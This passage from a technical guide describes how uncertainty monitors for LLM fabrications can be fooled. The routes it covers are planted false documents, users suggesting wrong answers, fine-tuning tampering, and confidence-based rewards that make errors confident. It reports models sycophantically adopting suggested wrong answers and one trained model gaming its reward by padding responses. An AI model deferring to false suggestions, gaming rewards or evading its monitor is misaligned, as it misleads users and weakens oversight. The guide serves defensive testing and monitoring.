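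The researchers then looked at questions that a model mostly got right without a document but mostly got wrong with a false one. Measured uncertainty on these questions stayed low and became more concentrated at low values in all three models. A fourth model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, showed relatively little change.

Two features of the design may exaggerate the result. The measure averaged only the ten most certain tokens in each answer, which can leave out the name or date the model was unsure of. Only the prompt with documents asked for a citation, which may add tokens that are easy to predict. That prompt also told the models to use only the sources provided, so a model that repeated the false document was following its instructions.

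Zhou and colleagues also trained probes on the models' hidden states. On TruthfulQA, their best probes had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.79, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for mean log-probability. Those tests didn't involve false documents, so they don't show whether a probe would catch the errors that false documents cause.

Even a document that contains nothing false can lead a model to a wrong answer. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, added one retrieved sentence to trivia questions. When the sentence didn't contain the answer, up to 70% of a model's right answers became wrong.

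### Testing with planted errors

A builder can measure the effect of false documents on a specific system:

1. Choose about 200 questions that the model answers correctly every time, both without documents and with correct ones.
2. Copy each correct document and change only the answer to a plausible wrong one. Keep the length and style the same, and have a person check that no other sentence gives the right answer away.
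3. Run both versions with the system's real instructions and its usual number of documents. Plant the error in one document first, then in several, because repetition matters.
4. Count how often the model gives the planted answer, and how many of those answers the monitor flags at its current threshold.
5. Compute the AUROC between the planted errors and the right answers from the unchanged documents.

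An AUROC below 0.5 would mean the planted errors look *more* certain than the right answers. The builder should plant the errors in a separate copy of the document collection, so that none reaches a user.

If the monitor misses most of the planted errors, it can also run the question without documents and compare the two answers. This catches every planted error that the model adopts on the chosen questions, because the model reliably answers them correctly without documents. But it also flags the answer whenever a correct document supplies something the model hasn't learned, which is the reason for retrieving documents. Disagreement should therefore trigger a check of the source rather than a refusal.

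### Users who push back

Users can also talk a model out of a right answer. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when asked "are you sure?", and their accuracy fell by 17% on average.

Tran separated the effect of a user disputing a model's answer from the effect of naming another one. On short factual questions, naming an answer had by far the larger effect. Models often adopted the named answer whether it was right or wrong, while errors were almost never corrected when the user asked again or agreed. Disputing an answer without naming another made answers unstable but no more accurate.

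Different scores moved in different directions within the same conversation. On Qwen2.5-7B, the model's stated confidence tended to fall over the conversation, even when accuracy was flat or rising. The likelihood of its answer, calculated from token probabilities, often rose on the same turns. P(True) hardly moved unless the user suggested a wrong answer. When the suggested answer replaced a right one, P(True) fell by an average of 0.85. That makes it the most promising of these scores for detecting this kind of error, though the result comes from one small model and 200 questions. Tran also cites earlier work in which likelihood rose as answers changed from right to wrong, so a monitor using token probabilities could rate the new answer as safer than the old one.

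Agreement between samples offers only limited protection against misleading suggestions. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) first asked seven models each multiple-choice question 50 or 100 times. In a separate conversation, they had each model answer the question, suggested a wrong option and asked whether it would switch. The table shows how often the models switched.

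| Questions | GPT-5.4, samples all agreed | GPT-5.4, samples differed | Seven-model average, all agreed | Seven-model average, differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 16.6% | 18.1% | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 9.8% | 16.3% | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 5.5% | 21.9% | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 13.9% | 29.9% | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Models generally switched answers more often when their samples had differed, so the first answer's score partly indicates whether pushback will change it. But on medical diagnosis, GPT-5.4 switched almost as often when all 50 samples had agreed. These figures include questions where the first answer was wrong. Guo and colleagues also measured agreement with ten options but applied the pressure with four, so the label may overstate how sure a model was in the second conversation.

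According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), a challenge that contains no new information can help a model correct itself if the model has room to reason before answering. Tran's models had to answer briefly, which may be why they so rarely corrected themselves when challenged.

A monitor should therefore keep the score of the first answer and treat a change of answer as a reason to flag it, unless the user has supplied evidence. It can then ask the original question in a new conversation, without the user's suggestion. If the model returns to its first answer, the suggestion probably caused the change. Asking again this way doesn't help with errors the model made from the start. In Tran's test, starting a new chat corrected none of the 81 wrong answers that had survived one repeat of the question.

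### Tampering with the model

Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, found that someone able to fine-tune a model can change its measured uncertainty without changing its answers. They tested multiple-choice questions, not free text. They only raised the uncertainty, which would cause false alarms, and didn't test whether tampering could make fabricated answers look certain, which would be worse for a monitor. Builders who run open models should restrict who can change the deployed files and check that those files match the ones they tested.

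### Rewarding a model for being confident

The developer's own training is a more ordinary risk. Reinforcement learning usually needs correct answers to check the model's output against, and these are expensive to collect. Several research groups have tried the model's confidence as the reward instead, since right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones.

In early experiments, rewarding a model for its own confidence improved its accuracy. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems. The reward was "self-certainty", a measure of how far the model's next-token probabilities are from an even spread over the vocabulary. Accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for training on correct answers. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai,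 Chen and colleagues, 2025) rewarded low token entropy and raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 11.0% to 27.0%. Rewarding only the correct answer format raised it to 15.6%. However, this experiment used the same 30 problems for training and testing. On grade-school mathematics, with separate test problems, the same model improved only from 90.6% to 91.1%, although Mistral 7B improved from 38.1% to 49.2%.

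This kind of reward makes the model give its favorite answer more often, whether or not that answer is right. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work this out for a reward that gives one point for matching the most common of several sampled answers. If that answer has probability p, and β is the penalty strength, as in preference training, a full update changes the probability to

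p_new = p × exp(1/β) / (p × exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, a probability of 60% becomes 80%, then 92%, then 97%. If the remaining probability belongs to a single rival, the entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.14 nats. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is correct, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 nats would have flagged a wrong answer before this training but would miss it afterwards. He et al. prove that the probability approaches 100% as long as the most common answer stays the same.

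They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems with five different confidence rewards. With the reward for matching the most common answer, accuracy at first rose as fast as in training on correct answers. It then fell while the reward kept rising. Other rewards failed in different ways:

- Rewarding the probability of the whole response, without dividing by length, produced very short responses.
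- Rewarding low entropy produced confident loops of repeated text.
- Self-certainty and agreement between samples got worse more slowly.

Adjusting the training settings mostly delayed the collapse. With the most stable settings, it came after about 1,000 steps.

The outcome of training depends on whether confidence and correctness agree at the start. He et al. trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 problems, and in 22 cases the training only strengthened the initial answer, whether right or wrong. Runs with 32 or 128 training problems remained stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed.

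Even a stable training run can harm a monitor. In one test, He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which its most common answer was nearly always wrong. Accuracy on other competition problems improved, but on the training problems the model's samples increasingly agreed on wrong answers, so errors that had been arbitrary became confident.

### When rewarding confidence improves calibration

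van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, report a more favorable result. Their method, RLSF, generates ten responses to each question and ranks them by the gap between the two most likely tokens at each position in the final answer. It then trains the model to prefer the responses with larger gaps, using either reinforcement learning or DPO. The table shows the ECE.

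| Model and questions | Before | Reinforcement learning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, common sense | 0.251 | 0.196 | 0.309 |
| Gemma 2 2B, school science | 0.161 | 0.051 | 0.188 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, simple arithmetic | 0.208 | 0.184 | 0.251 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, grade-school mathematics | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.382 |
| Gemma 2 2B, simple arithmetic | 0.074 | 0.078 | 0.105 |
| Gemma 2 2B, grade-school mathematics | 0.122 | 0.125 | 0.174 |

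Reinforcement learning lowered the error in four cases and raised it slightly in two. DPO made it worse in five of the six.

Gemma showed the largest improvement, on science questions that it answered with 97% accuracy. Overconfidence can therefore account for at most 0.03 of its initial error of 0.161. The rest must have been underconfidence, which a reward for confidence corrects. Phi-2's improvement may come from its rise in accuracy from 54.5% to 61.1%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence rose slightly, from about 80% to 81%. The paper doesn't report AUROC, so it doesn't show whether ranking improved. The researchers warn that the method may reinforce confident errors caused by gaps in a model's knowledge.

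Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence on ranking. After they trained a model on self-certainty, its scores separated its right and wrong answers to mathematics problems more clearly than the scores of a model trained on correct answers did. The result depended on updating the scorer along with the model. When a frozen copy of the original model computed the reward, the trained model learned to raise the reward by adding an already solved problem to its responses, and accuracy collapsed around step 100.

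### Keeping the monitored score out of training

The safest rule is not to train a model on the score that will monitor it. The rule also covers indirect uses, such as keeping only the most confident responses as training examples, or choosing between versions of a model by how rarely the monitor flags them. Both practices select for low scores, which confident errors also receive.

This rule has moderate support. The mathematics shows how such training can hide errors, and He and colleagues observed the collapse with five rewards, but mostly on small models solving mathematics problems. Zhao and colleagues' results show that training on confidence doesn't always damage the score. None of these studies counted the fabrications that a monitor with a fixed threshold missed before and after the training.

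If a model has been trained on its own confidence, switching to another uncertainty score is not a reliable fix, because the same training can lower token entropy and make samples agree. The developer needs a check that doesn't depend on the model's own probabilities, such as comparing answers with documents. This doesn't apply in the same way to rewards that compare confidence with whether the answer was correct, like the one Damani and colleagues used.

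Developers who use a confidence reward anyway should set aside labelled questions and track AUROC, the catch rate at the monitor's threshold and response length throughout training. Accuracy can rise while the remaining errors become harder to detect, so tracking accuracy alone is not enough. Builders who use a commercial model usually can't find out which rewards its developer used, which is another reason to repeat the labelled test with every new version.
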